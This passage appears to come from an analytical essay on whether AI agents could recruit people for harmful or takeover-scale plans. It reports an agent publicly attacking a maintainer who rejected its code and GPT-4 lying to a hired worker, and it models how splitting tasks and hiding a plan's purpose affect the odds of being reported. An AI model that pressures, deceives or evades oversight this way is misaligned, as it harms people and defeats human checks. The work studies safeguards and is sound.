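An agent can also try to make refusing unpleasant. In February 2026, an agent on GitHub proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. 404 Media quotes the post's complaint that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

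The attack did not get the code accepted. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up to his first account, Shambaugh explains that the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The maintainers also decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. Hardly anyone would have noticed the rejected code change otherwise, but Shambaugh wrote about the attack on his blog, and several news outlets covered the agent's bad behavior.

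The agent persuaded some readers who had nothing at stake, but not Shambaugh, whose decision it needed to change. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally when people had followed a link straight to its post without reading his account or the full discussion.

The attack may not have been the agent's own idea. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The operator described supervising the agent very lightly, with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

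The code request, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, but its GitHub activity stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

One failed attempt isn't enough to estimate how often pressure works. Shambaugh had a blog, the support of other maintainers and little to lose by refusing. Someone with an embarrassing secret, or someone who depended on the agent for money, might well have given in. People who give in to threats also have good reason to keep quiet about it, so failed threats are probably overrepresented in the public record.

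## People who help without knowing the purpose

People can refuse a harmful request on principle only if they can see the harm in it. Milgram's volunteers had some reason to think they were hurting someone, and many stopped. A driver who delivers a sealed box has no such reason, even if its contents are harmful. The driver may turn the job down because the pay is poor or the van is full, but those reasons apply equally to harmless deliveries.

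People who don't know a plan's purpose decide whether to help based on how the task looks. A driver asked to move a box would respond the same way whether the box was for an AI takeover or a new café.

### False identities, false purposes and partial descriptions

Someone organising a surprise party for a colleague may mislead people in several ways. She uses a false identity if she phones the colleague and pretends to be from a restaurant. She gives a false purpose if she says in her own name that Saturday's dinner is to meet a client. She gives a true but partial description if she orders a lemon cake for Saturday without telling the baker that it's part of a secret.

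People who are told a lie can check it. The colleague can ring the restaurant back, or ask the client about Saturday. The baker hasn't been told anything false, and nearly all trade works like this, since few bakers ask what a cake is for. If the baker does ask, the organiser has to explain, lie or say that it's private.

An AI that hires someone under a false identity does not necessarily make them an unwitting helper, because they can know exactly what the job is for and still be wrong about who is paying for it.

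### The worker who asked about a robot

The best-known case of an AI deceiving a hired worker comes from a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, published most of the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*. The testers told the model to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. The worker did not know that the model's instructions gave its overall aim as "ARA" (autonomous replication and adaptation), which roughly means gaining resources and making copies of itself.

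GPT-4 wrote the job description and offered $20. The worker asked which email address to use and had the account ready 16 minutes after they first exchanged greetings. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA, so it sent the worker a screenshot. He solved the puzzle, then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told him it had a vision impairment, and he solved a second puzzle about five minutes later.

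The human testers gave the model substantial help. They chose the task and supplied the TaskRabbit account, a phone number, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it and the false name Mary Brown. The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the screen to it in text. When it got stuck on the CAPTCHA at the login page, it planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher deleted that idea and wrote in a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model invented the excuse itself, although the false name in its instructions was also a fairly obvious hint that it could deceive people.

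Cox's Vice report on the test relied on OpenAI's short description, which ended with the worker providing the answers. In the full transcript, the answers came too late. The model gave the worker five stars, a kind review and a 10% tip before it returned to the login page, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. A reply within five minutes would be excellent for almost any other task that needs a person.

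This single case doesn't show how often such a lie succeeds, or even whether this man believed it. The emoji suggests that he was more curious than alarmed. Three years later, people were applying in large numbers for errands on RentAHuman, which openly advertises AI employers, so telling him the truth might have worked just as well. It is more revealing that he asked nothing about the customer while making the account, and became suspicious only when the customer needed help with something most people can do for themselves.

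### Why phishing rates differ so much

Phishing experiments provide far more data. The sender of a phishing message poses as someone the recipient trusts, so that the recipient will click a link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations as training.

Phishing success rates vary widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an AI system looked people up online and wrote to each of them without human help, and 54% clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while an ordinary spam email got 12%. In a survey that finished in May 2025, reported in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers saw AI-written phishing emails and chose "open the link" 36.9% of the time. But in the exercises that organisations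 run on their own staff, the median click rate was 1.4% by email and 2% by phone, according to Verizon's annual survey of security breaches, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The phone figure is less reliable, because the summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) charts only 35 campaigns by voice, text or other routes besides email.

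Much of the gap probably comes from who the people were and what they expected. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up for a study in return for a $5 gift card or donation, told the researchers where they worked or studied, and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They were more or less expecting a message from a stranger who knew about their work. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the true rate for such volunteers could easily be anywhere from 35% to 73%.

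Francia and colleagues' participants knew that every email was a simulation and only said what they would do with it, so the 36.9% is better evidence of how plausible the emails looked than of how people behave at work. The emails with the most personal detail did best, at 43.0%, compared with 31.9% for those that mentioned only the workplace. But wrong details put people off. One participant was asked to bring lesson plans but had never written one. When participants explained their ratings, about three-quarters of their comments about an email's request gave the request as a reason for suspicion.

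A large field experiment by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, produced results between these extremes. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university, who had received a warning a week before the emails began. About 4% clicked on a general email and 10.0% on one that an AI had personalised. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each person got 24.2% to click, but wrote to only about a hundred people. The study used fairly small AI models and the staff had been warned, so a stronger model writing to people with no warning would probably get more than 10% to click.

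More information about a person did not always make the AI's emails more effective. Around 12% of people with little or moderate information online clicked on its personalized emails, about twice the rate among people with the most information. The AI tended to paraphrase long profiles vaguely, but it repeated the few facts in short ones.

The subject of a message can matter as much as the audience. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports on emails that an AI wrote to people in one educational organisation. An email on a timely subject got clicks from 40 of 227 people (17.6%), while one on a common phishing theme got a click from 1 of 216. This nearly fortyfold difference is about as large as the gap between Heiding and colleagues' volunteers and the median workplace exercise. So there is no general rate at which AI deceives people, and an estimate for one request is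 of little use for predicting the next.

Even a very low click rate can be enough if the plan needs only one person to click and anyone will do. If each of 200 people independently has a 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.986²⁰⁰, or about 94%. If the plan needs one particular person to click, the chance is 1.4%.

### A click is much less than a day's work

People who fall for phishing do so quickly. NINJIO (2026), which sells security training, summarises Verizon's findings and gives a median of under 60 seconds between a phishing email and someone entering a password. That time is presumably measured from when the person opens the email, since many emails sit unread for hours. The figure leaves out people who stopped to think and then did nothing. A minute is hardly enough time to ask a colleague whether the message looks right.

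Clicking a link is also a small act, and fewer people do anything more. Of the 684 people who received AI-written emails in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, 87 clicked (12.7%) and 35 entered data (5.1%). Three in five of those who clicked therefore stopped at the next page, where entering data would have taken perhaps another half a minute.

A person who works on a job for a day has hours to notice something odd, mention it at lunch or look up the customer. If only two in five people continued at each stage, about one in a hundred would get through five stages. Paid workers would surely do better, because they have agreed to finish the job and want the money. But the 54% click rate in 2024 is still very weak evidence of how many would spend a day on a stranger's project.

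Phishing rates could also underestimate how often people would help an agent that offers ordinary work. Employers train their staff to distrust unexpected links, and a request for a password is suspicious in itself. Hardly anyone learns to distrust a small paid errand, so the response to RentAHuman's listings is a better guide for such tasks.

### Who is responsible when the helper is innocent

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks who is to blame when an AI agent hires people online and their separate jobs add up to a crime. He works mainly from English law, which has long held human organisers responsible for crimes they commit through innocent agents. Suppose a man at a railway station asks a porter to fetch "his" suitcase, which belongs to another passenger. If the porter believes the man and fetches it, the law regards the porter as an innocent agent and the man as the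 thief.

The porter's protection depends on what he knew. To be guilty of helping with a crime, a person must at least know the essential facts that make it one. If the porter saw another name on the label and decided not to ask, he might lose that protection, because wilful ignorance can count as a guilty state of mind.

Under the innocent agent principle, responsibility passes to whoever gave the instructions, but an AI agent that gives instructions cannot be held responsible because it is not a legal person and the law does not regard it as capable of intending anything. If the agent broke the law while following a lawful instruction, its user did not intend the crime and its developer may not have foreseen it. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm by machines whose behaviour their makers could not predict.

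Krook considers five scenarios and assesses the liability of four parties in each: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired workers. In one of the 20 verdicts, a user who asks for the crime is clearly guilty. Ten verdicts depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine the party is not liable. The count of nine overstates the gap in liability, since five of those verdicts are for AI agents, which no court could convict under current law.

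The gap in criminal liability is widest when an AI agent turns to crime on its own. The workers it hires are then the only people who might be liable, and only if they knew what they were doing, so nobody is guilty if none of them knew.

Krook rejects the idea of punishing the AI, partly because it is unclear what would be punished. Punishing a single conversation achieves nothing if the user can open another, and punishing the whole model also affects every conversation in which the AI did nothing wrong. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say whether a goal belongs to one run or to the model.

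He would rather place duties on people. Hired workers might have to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, for example by making enquiries before accepting a very large transfer of money. He also proposes strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge.

If workers had a duty to ask questions, their ignorance would be less useful to an agent with a harmful plan, because the agent would have to replace a partial description with either the truth or a lie that someone could check. Strict liability for the workers seems too harsh, because most errands give them nothing to ask about and somebody earning $25 can't investigate an employer. The marketplace that handles the payment is better placed to investigate, because its staff can look at all of the employer's jobs together.

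A helper's legal innocence may also be a disadvantage for the agent. An accomplice who knew about the crime has a reason to keep quiet afterwards, but an innocent helper can show the police every message without admitting to a crime.

### The costs of dividing a task

Splitting a project into parts that look innocent creates the same extra work and delay as splitting any other project. Suppose the organiser of a village fair wants to surprise everyone with a marquee, so one person measures the field, another cuts the poles, a third sews the canvas and a fourth puts it up. The organiser has to find four people, wait for each in turn and pass on the measurements, whereas a single tent-maker who knew the plan could have done the whole job.

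Dividing a project into more parts also creates more chances for mistakes. If each part independently has a 95% chance of coming out right, ten parts will all be right about 60% of the time and twenty parts about 36% of the time. In an ordinary team, people catch many of these errors by talking to each other. The person sewing the canvas would ask how long the poles were. People who don't know they are working on the same thing can't do this, so the organiser has to notice every mismatch alone.

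Writing instructions that people can follow without knowing the purpose would be hard for an agent like Luna, which lost track of its own staff handbook. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes and could write much more exact instructions, which would help most with familiar work. On a project that nobody has done before, the instructions have to change as people discover problems. The baristas in Stockholm could spot such problems only because they knew what the café was for.

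Some tasks reveal their purpose. A surveyor can measure a field without hearing about the fair, but the lawyer who drafts the fair's contract has to know what the parties are agreeing to. People usually need to know the purpose of work that requires judgement, because they have to decide what would serve that purpose. Even a simple request can prompt questions if it makes no sense coming from that customer, as GPT-4's second request did. People who help regularly also see more of the plan than people who help once.

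Some suppliers have to run the same checks on every customer, even when an order looks innocent. A pharmacist needs a prescription for many medicines, and a bank generally has to confirm who its customer is and may ask where the money came from. GPT-4 did not have to open its own payment account in the 2023 test because the testers had given it a debit card. Most goods and services involve no such check, so these checks protect against particular purchases much more than against plans in general.

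These difficulties mostly affect roles that were already hard to fill. Recruiting people who don't know the purpose is easiest for simple errands, which plenty of people are willing to do anyway. People who cannot be replaced usually need to understand what they are agreeing to, as the three siblings must when they sell their house.

They could still be wrong about what the buyer wants it for, and so could the officials in Forethought's scenarios who approve robot purchases. Asking more questions might not help those officials, because the plan that later uses the robots may not exist yet.

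## People who report the plan

A person who reports an agent's request can undo everything the agent has arranged so far, whereas a refusal usually just delays it. Someone organising a surprise party can easily replace a friend who won't bring balloons, but if that friend mentions the party to the guest of honour, the surprise is ruined, even if thirty other people have agreed to come.

A report matters only if it reaches someone able to intervene. That person might work for the company that runs the AI agent, the marketplace where the agent hires people, the bank that handles its payments, or the police. The reporting rate, *r*, is the chance that a person the agent approaches alerts someone who can intervene.

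Reports can come from people the agent tries to recruit or from people already taking part. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, quotes research on accounting fraud by Dai and Handley-Schachler, who point out that either group may expose a shared fraud. The risk from trying to recruit people depends mainly on how many the agent asks. The risk from participants also depends on how long the plan lasts, because any of them can have second thoughts at any time before it is finished.

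### Filling every role before the first report

Suppose an agent is trying to fill a replaceable role by asking one person at a time. Each person accepts with probability *a*, reports with probability *r*, or refuses quietly. Someone who agrees and then reports counts as reporting. If *P* is the chance of filling the role before anyone reports, then

*P* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*P*,

because either the first person accepts, or they refuse quietly and the agent tries again with the same chance *P*. Solving this gives *P* = *a*/(*a* + *r*). Filling *n* roles means succeeding *n* times in a row, so the chance of filling them all before the first report is (*a*/(*a* + *r*))ⁿ.

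With an acceptance rate of 30%, the chances are:

| Reporting rate | One role | Ten roles | Fifty roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| 2% | 94% | 52% | 4% |
| 10% | 75% | 6% | below 0.001% |

A 2% reporting rate would hardly affect a plan that needs one helper, but it would almost certainly stop one that needs fifty. The agent would have an even chance of filling ten roles if about one in 46 people approached reported the plan, and an even chance of filling fifty if only about one in 240 did.

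The formula depends only on the ratio of reports to acceptances, so quiet refusals don't enter into it. If both rates were ten times lower, at 3% and 0.2%, the chance of filling ten roles would still be 52%. The agent would need to approach about 333 people instead of 33, which would delay it but would not make a report more likely. If only the acceptance rate fell to 3% and the reporting rate stayed at 2%, the chance would drop to 0.6%. People who would never report a harmful plan can therefore still help protect against it by refusing, because the agent then has to approach more people, some of whom will report it.

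Better persuasion helps the agent only modestly. If the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 36% while the reporting rate stays at 2%, the agent's chance of filling ten roles rises from 52% to 58%.

An agent that hurries is more likely to be reported. The formula assumes that the agent stops asking once it has enough helpers. If it writes to a hundred people at once to avoid waiting for replies, all hundred learn of the request, even if it needs only a few of them. At a reporting rate of 2%, the chance that none of them reports it is 13%.

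The formula also assumes that people decide independently and that the reporting rate is the same throughout, but decisions to report are likely to be linked, just as refusals are. If there is a 50% chance that nobody would report a particular request and a 50% chance that 4% of people would, the average reporting rate is still 2%, but the chance of filling ten roles rises from 52% to 64%, and the chance of filling fifty rises from 4% to about 50%. For a large plan, how people react to the agent's particular request therefore matters much more than the average reporting rate across many kinds of request.

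When only one person can fill a role, that person's refusal stops the plan as surely as a report does. But after a refusal, the agent can still try a different plan.

### How often people report

Phishing exercises provide one of the few direct measurements of how often people report. DomainTools (2025), quoting Verizon's survey of security breaches, says that about 5% of employees report a simulated phishing email, compared with about 21% of those trained more recently. The median click rate in Verizon's next survey was 1.4%. That suggests three or four people report for each one who clicks, or fifteen among recently trained staff, but these ratios are rough because the figures come from different years and probably different organisations.

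Under the formula, a phishing campaign would have about a 22% chance of getting a click before anyone reported it, or 6% against recently trained staff, if one report were enough to stop it. Real campaigns succeed more often because a report doesn't stop the emails that have already arrived.

The 5% and 21% figures may not apply to a stranger who gets an odd request from an agent. Employees have been told to watch for phishing and know whom to tell, and reporting an email takes a few seconds. Someone hired online for a strange errand may not know who runs the agent, and may doubt that the police would care. But a person who realised that an agent was asking for help with something terrible would have a far stronger reason to report it than an employee who gets a fake parcel notice.

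Workplace fraud is closer to a secret plan, because the people involved are trying to hide something serious. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of them, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* adds that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method, and that 55% of the tips came from employees.

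The 43% is the share of discovered frauds that came to light through a tip. It is not the rate at which people report fraud, because nobody knows how many colleagues noticed those frauds and said nothing, or how many other frauds remain secret. If ten colleagues saw signs of a fraud and only one reported it, the case would still count toward the 43%, even though the other nine kept quiet.

The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, but a fraudster can often work alone and let colleagues see nothing unusual. An agent that needs help has to ask someone for it, which gives that person something to report from the first day.

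### Leaks from people already taking part

The best-known model of leaks comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to know whether a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, supposes that each participant has a small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. With *N* participants, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes uses this as the expected number of exposures per year. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

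*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ)).

To estimate *p*, he used three secrets that had come out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that.

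| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p*, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

These estimates are deliberately low. The PRISM case counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, although far fewer people would have known about the programme, and a larger count lowers the estimated chance that any one person leaks. Even so, at the lowest estimate, a secret shared by about 1,250 people would have a 5% chance of coming out within ten years.

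In this model, a plan with 100 participants that lasts one week looks very unlikely to be exposed. At the highest estimate of *p*, the chance of at least one exposure in a year is about 2.4%. Dividing by 52 gives about 0.05% for the week, or one in 2,000.

The formula gives odd results for very large groups because it caps the expected number of exposures at one a year, no matter how many people know the secret. Grimes calculates that a moon-landing hoax involving NASA's 411,000 staff would take 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. If each of those people independently had a 4.09-in-a-million chance of exposing it each year, it would take about 1.8 years to reach that chance.

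The answer also depends on the unit of time. A later version, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), uses weeks and finds that a secret shared by 886,640 drug-company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. The yearly formula gives just over three years for the same number of people and practically the same leak rate. The difference is negligible for 100 people, so it doesn't affect the 0.05%.

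Grimes also corrected the original model for groups that grow or shrink. It had suggested that, for a one-off event known to 5,000 people, the chance of exposure would peak at 38% after 29 years and then fall as those people died. But the chance that a secret has come out by a given date can't fall over time, because the secret can't become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) adds up the risk over time as the number of participants changes, instead of applying the latest number to the whole period. The results for groups of constant size stay the same. For an agent that recruits its 100 helpers steadily over the week, the corrected model gives about half the risk that the original would, since the average number of participants is 50.

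### Why strangers are different from staff

Recruiting those 100 people appears far riskier than keeping the plan secret for the week afterwards. If 30% of the people approached accept and 2% report the plan, the chance of filling all 100 roles before the first report is only about 0.2%.

That contrast is unrealistically sharp. The people in Grimes's cases worked for established institutions that had chosen and paid them and could dismiss them. Many probably thought their work was legitimate, and many of those he counted knew nothing worth leaking. Somebody who has just accepted a job from an unknown agent has no career there to protect and no colleagues to be loyal to.

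The model also spreads the risk evenly over time. A new helper may be most likely to talk in the first few days, while they are still wondering what they have agreed to. An annual rate from long-lasting secrets is very weak evidence about that first week, because people who have kept a secret for ten years have already shown that they can. If each of 100 new helpers had a 1% chance of reporting the plan in the first week, the chance of at least one report would be 63%, more than a thousand times the model's figure.

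Grimes's estimate of *p* also depends heavily on how he counts participants. Only 28 FBI analysts took part in the misleading hair analysis, though the scandal spread well beyond them. Using 28 instead of 500 raises the estimate from 0.02% to about 0.4% a year. The risk for 100 people over a week would still be less than 1%, so better counting alone would not make the model fit a group of strangers.

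### Missing secrets and people outside the plot

Hagen's main objection is that Grimes's sample contains only secrets that came out. Nobody can list the ones that didn't, so nobody can calculate what share of conspiracies fail. If most plots stay hidden, a typical participant is better at keeping quiet than the three cases suggest. Grimes accepts that this could make his estimates too high, but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. That could be true, but the headcount error depends on how many people really knew, and Grimes has no way to measure how many secrets are still hidden, which determines the sampling error.

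Hagen also disputes Grimes's figure of 25 years for the Tuskegee case. The study began in 1932, but Grimes counts from 1947, when doctors had an effective treatment and still withheld it. Hagen replies that deceiving the men was wrong from the beginning and that, in any case, the relevant period is how long people kept the secret. Counting all 40 years would lower the estimate of *p* from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

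The philosopher M Dentith raises a different problem in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*. The model is supposed to measure how often participants give a secret away, but its data come from three people who exposed conspiracies they weren't part of. Snowden saw himself as an outsider who had discovered the surveillance. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, was a worried public health official, and Frederic Whitehurst found the FBI's errors while checking other people's work.

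Hagen thinks this goes a little too far, because all three worked inside the institutions concerned and were much better placed than the public to notice something. For an agent's plan, the corresponding people would be a helper's housemates and colleagues, or the staff of a hiring website. The agent never approaches these people, so the approach formula leaves them out unless *r* includes reports from anyone the helper tells. A helper with no intention of reporting an odd job might still mention it at dinner to someone who then reports it.

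The number of people in a plot can also make a leak seem more likely than it is. Dentith points out that only a few members of a large conspiracy may know its purpose. If 90 of 100 helpers have seen only an ordinary errand, those 90 have little to leak.

### When it pays to defect

Some conspirators have much better reasons to talk than others. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (Dentith, 2022) discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by exposing it. An unhappy employee of a fraudulent firm may fear losing their job, but a generous reward and a promise of immunity could make talking the better choice.

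Dentith argues that defectibility, or how likely insiders are to expose a plot, can change with circumstances. An official may risk punishment for revealing a government cover-up under one president but expect thanks for it under the next. A fierce leader may also frighten people into silence. So if nobody has yet exposed a plot, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Someone helping with an agent's plan probably risks least by reporting it at the start, before they have broken any law. An offer of leniency could reduce the risk for those who already have.

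Any estimate of what people gain or lose by reporting a plan has to include their consciences. Hagen stresses how much Snowden risked and gave up, so someone counting only money and personal safety would have expected him to keep quiet. People who understood a takeover-scale plan could be moved to report it despite similar risks and losses, since they and their families would have to live with the result.

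### Why a conspiracy might stay small

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models what happens when someone reports wrongdoing in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), including cases where colleagues secretly agree to discredit that person.

Suppose *m* people conspire, and each independently has a probability *ρ* of later disclosing the plot. The chance that none of them discloses it is (1 − *ρ*)ᵐ. If *ρ* is 5%, four conspirators have about an 81% chance of keeping the secret, and eight have about 66%. In the model, the plot is certain to succeed once it has enough members to convince the managers. Any further member only makes exposure more likely, so a rational group stops recruiting at the smallest size that works.

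Ercole's example is a case at the Countess of Chester Hospital, where an employment tribunal found that the chairman and three directors had conspired to remove a chief executive who had raised concerns about the board. This is only one case of a small group, and its four members already knew each other and had the authority they needed. The model assumes that conspirators can find one another and talk in secret, but an agent hiring strangers would have to take most of its risks at that stage.

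Ercole's model also leaves out the advantages of spare helpers, because it assumes that a plan with enough members always succeeds. Even so, a plan needing dozens of people who understand its purpose would probably be much harder to keep secret than one needing three or four.

The model also shows why people may keep quiet even when they want the plot to fail. Let *B* be what a conspirator gains from a report that others believe, *C* what the conspirator loses by making any report, and *F* the added punishment if nobody believes it. Reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of being believed is above (*C* + *F*)/(*B* + *F*). If *B* is 10, *C* is 1 and *F* is 5, that chance must be above 40%. Reducing the punishment to 2 lowers the threshold to 25%.

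A person who thinks an AI agent has asked them to help it seize power might expect the police to laugh at them, and under this model that alone could stop them from reporting it. Protecting people who turn out to be mistaken should therefore lead to more reports, but also more false alarms.

### When a report comes too late

Reaction time is the time between a report and an intervention that stops the plan. The approach formula and Grimes's model both treat it as zero. In practice, someone has to read the report, believe it, find out who can act, and persuade them to do so.

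Grimes's own cases show how long this can take. Hagen recounts that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers covered the story and Congress looked into it, but little changed. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also gave warnings before Edward Snowden did. Snowden's disclosures had a much greater effect because he brought documents that proved them.

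Buxtun tried several times to stop the Tuskegee study before a newspaper story exposed it in 1972. A separate group that included Bill Jenkins of the Public Health Service sent an editorial condemning the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it.

The FBI case fits Grimes's model worst. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and Grimes starts the six years in 1992 because the FBI knew about the problems by then. The six years therefore measure how long the FBI took to respond to an employee who was already complaining, and are almost no evidence of how long its staff could keep a secret. Yet Grimes's highest estimate of *p*, the one behind the 0.05%, comes from this case.

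The person who receives a report may have something to lose by believing it. In Ercole's model, hospital managers who expect to leave soon have little reason to investigate, because an investigation costs money now and the harm from ignoring the report comes later. Colleagues who believe the report may not support it either, since giving evidence could draw attention to their own conduct. Protecting whistleblowers' jobs can then increase the number of reports without making managers more likely to act on them. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, executives sent consultants who had raised the alarm about deaths among newborn babies into mediation with the nurse they had reported, and made them apologise to her in writing.

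An agent benefits from every report that people ignore. If only one report in ten leads anyone to act, a reporting rate of 2% has the same effect as a rate of 0.2%, and the chance of filling fifty roles rises from 4% to 72%. This estimate is probably too favourable to the agent, because several reports are harder to dismiss than one. An agent that filled fifty roles at the original rates would prompt about 3.3 reports on average. Somebody might notice that the requests came from the same sender if all the reports reached one office, but might not if each went to a different police force.

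A report that people believe must also arrive early enough to stop the plan. Suppose an agent fills its 50 roles steadily over 20 days and the plan is complete on the last day. If stopping it takes 10 days from the first report, only reports from the first 10 days can help. By then the agent has filled 25 roles, so its chance of success rises from 4% to about 20%. If stopping it took more than 20 days, no report would come in time.

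The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen cites, likewise argues that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their aim. Ercole's model assumes that colleagues who discredit a whistleblower get the decision they want before anyone discovers the plot. Late discovery can still lead to punishment and discourage the next attempt, but it may not undo the harm. In the ACFE's fraud cases, 56% of the victims recovered none of their money. Early discovery matters even more for a takeover-scale plan, because people could not reverse it once it had succeeded.

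Sending a report rarely takes long. The ACFE found that people sent 46% of fraud tips by web form and 34% by email, so most tips could reach an investigator within minutes. Stopping an ordinary AI agent can also be quick once somebody with access decides to do it. But the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh kept it running for six more days, although the attack was publicly known.

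## Whether a plan that needs people fits within one run

People answer slowly, some refuse, and a few report what an agent asked of them. If the agent's run is short, these facts seem to rule out any plan that depends on people. The argument has five premises:

1. The plan has human steps.
2. People take hours to weeks to complete them.
3. The plan needs enough people for refusals and reports to matter.
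4. The run ends before the plan is finished.
5. Nothing carries the plan into another run.

If all five are true, the plan fails. But the list combines an argument about time with an argument about exposure, and these depend on different premises.

The argument about time applies even to a plan that needs very few people. Suppose a plan needs one signature from a committee that meets in ten days. An agent whose run lasts three days cannot get the signature, even if every member is willing to sign and none would report anything.

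The argument about exposure applies even if the run never ends. An agent that has to approach fifty strangers may fail because one of them reports it, and this could happen just as easily in a run that lasts a year. Somebody also has to act on the report before the plan is finished, a condition missing from the list.

An agent can save time by asking many people at once, but more people will then know about its plan.

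Both arguments apply only if the plan includes steps that people must take. If the run ends before those steps are done, the plan cannot be finished within one run, and if nothing carries the plan on after that, it fails altogether. How long a run lasts and what survives it depend on how developers build and operate agents. A developer could therefore make the argument fail by letting agents run for longer, even if people behaved the same way.

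Runs already vary widely in length. *Artificial Id* (2026), a proposal for AI agents with lasting drives, describes long-running agents that stay active for hours or days on one objective and then stop. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents in a July 2026 OpenAI test had budgets large enough to run for many days. An agent that pauses between emails could last much longer.

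### Whether the agent would gain anything in time

Run length also affects whether an agent would want to start such a plan. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses an AI that cares only about its reward on the current episode. An episode is a set of actions that share one reward. A developer may score parts of one run separately or give a single score for the combined work of several runs, so an episode can be shorter or longer than a run.

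Such an AI has reason to take control from people only if it can finish before the reward arrives, or if it can get help from other episodes. An AI that gets its reward after building one small training exercise has almost no time to do this, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode may have plenty.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers training on month-long episodes in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). In such training, an AI that wanted only reward would have a reason to support an effort to seize control of the reward process, provided the effort paid off within the month. A month is long enough for many people to answer an email, do a few days' work and deliver the result.

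Carlsmith also thinks longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to care about what happens after the episode, because it gets used to reasoning about distant consequences. He is tentative, since training on a month-long episode still gives a model no direct reason to care about the following year. But a model that did care would not have to finish the plan itself if it expected a later run to do so.

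Developers can keep episodes small. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests giving many agents narrow tasks and small budgets instead of telling one agent to advance AI research as a whole. These agents would collaborate less well, so a company in a hurry may not want to do this.

### Ten roles in two stages

Suppose a plan has ten replaceable roles in two stages of five, and the second stage can begin only after the first is finished. Each person approached has a 30% chance of accepting and a 2% chance of reporting. Everyone answers after one day, and each stage takes two days of work once its roles are filled. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a request of this kind.

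An agent that asks one person at a time still has to make about 33 requests on average, and has a 52% chance of filling the roles before anyone reports it. If each reply takes a day and the work takes four days, the plan takes about 37 days.

If the agent asks 25 people at once for each stage, the plan takes only six days. But 50 people know about it, and the chance that none of them reports it is 36%. Each stage also has about a 9% chance of getting fewer than five acceptances. Allowing for both problems, the agent has about a 31% chance of filling all ten roles without a report.

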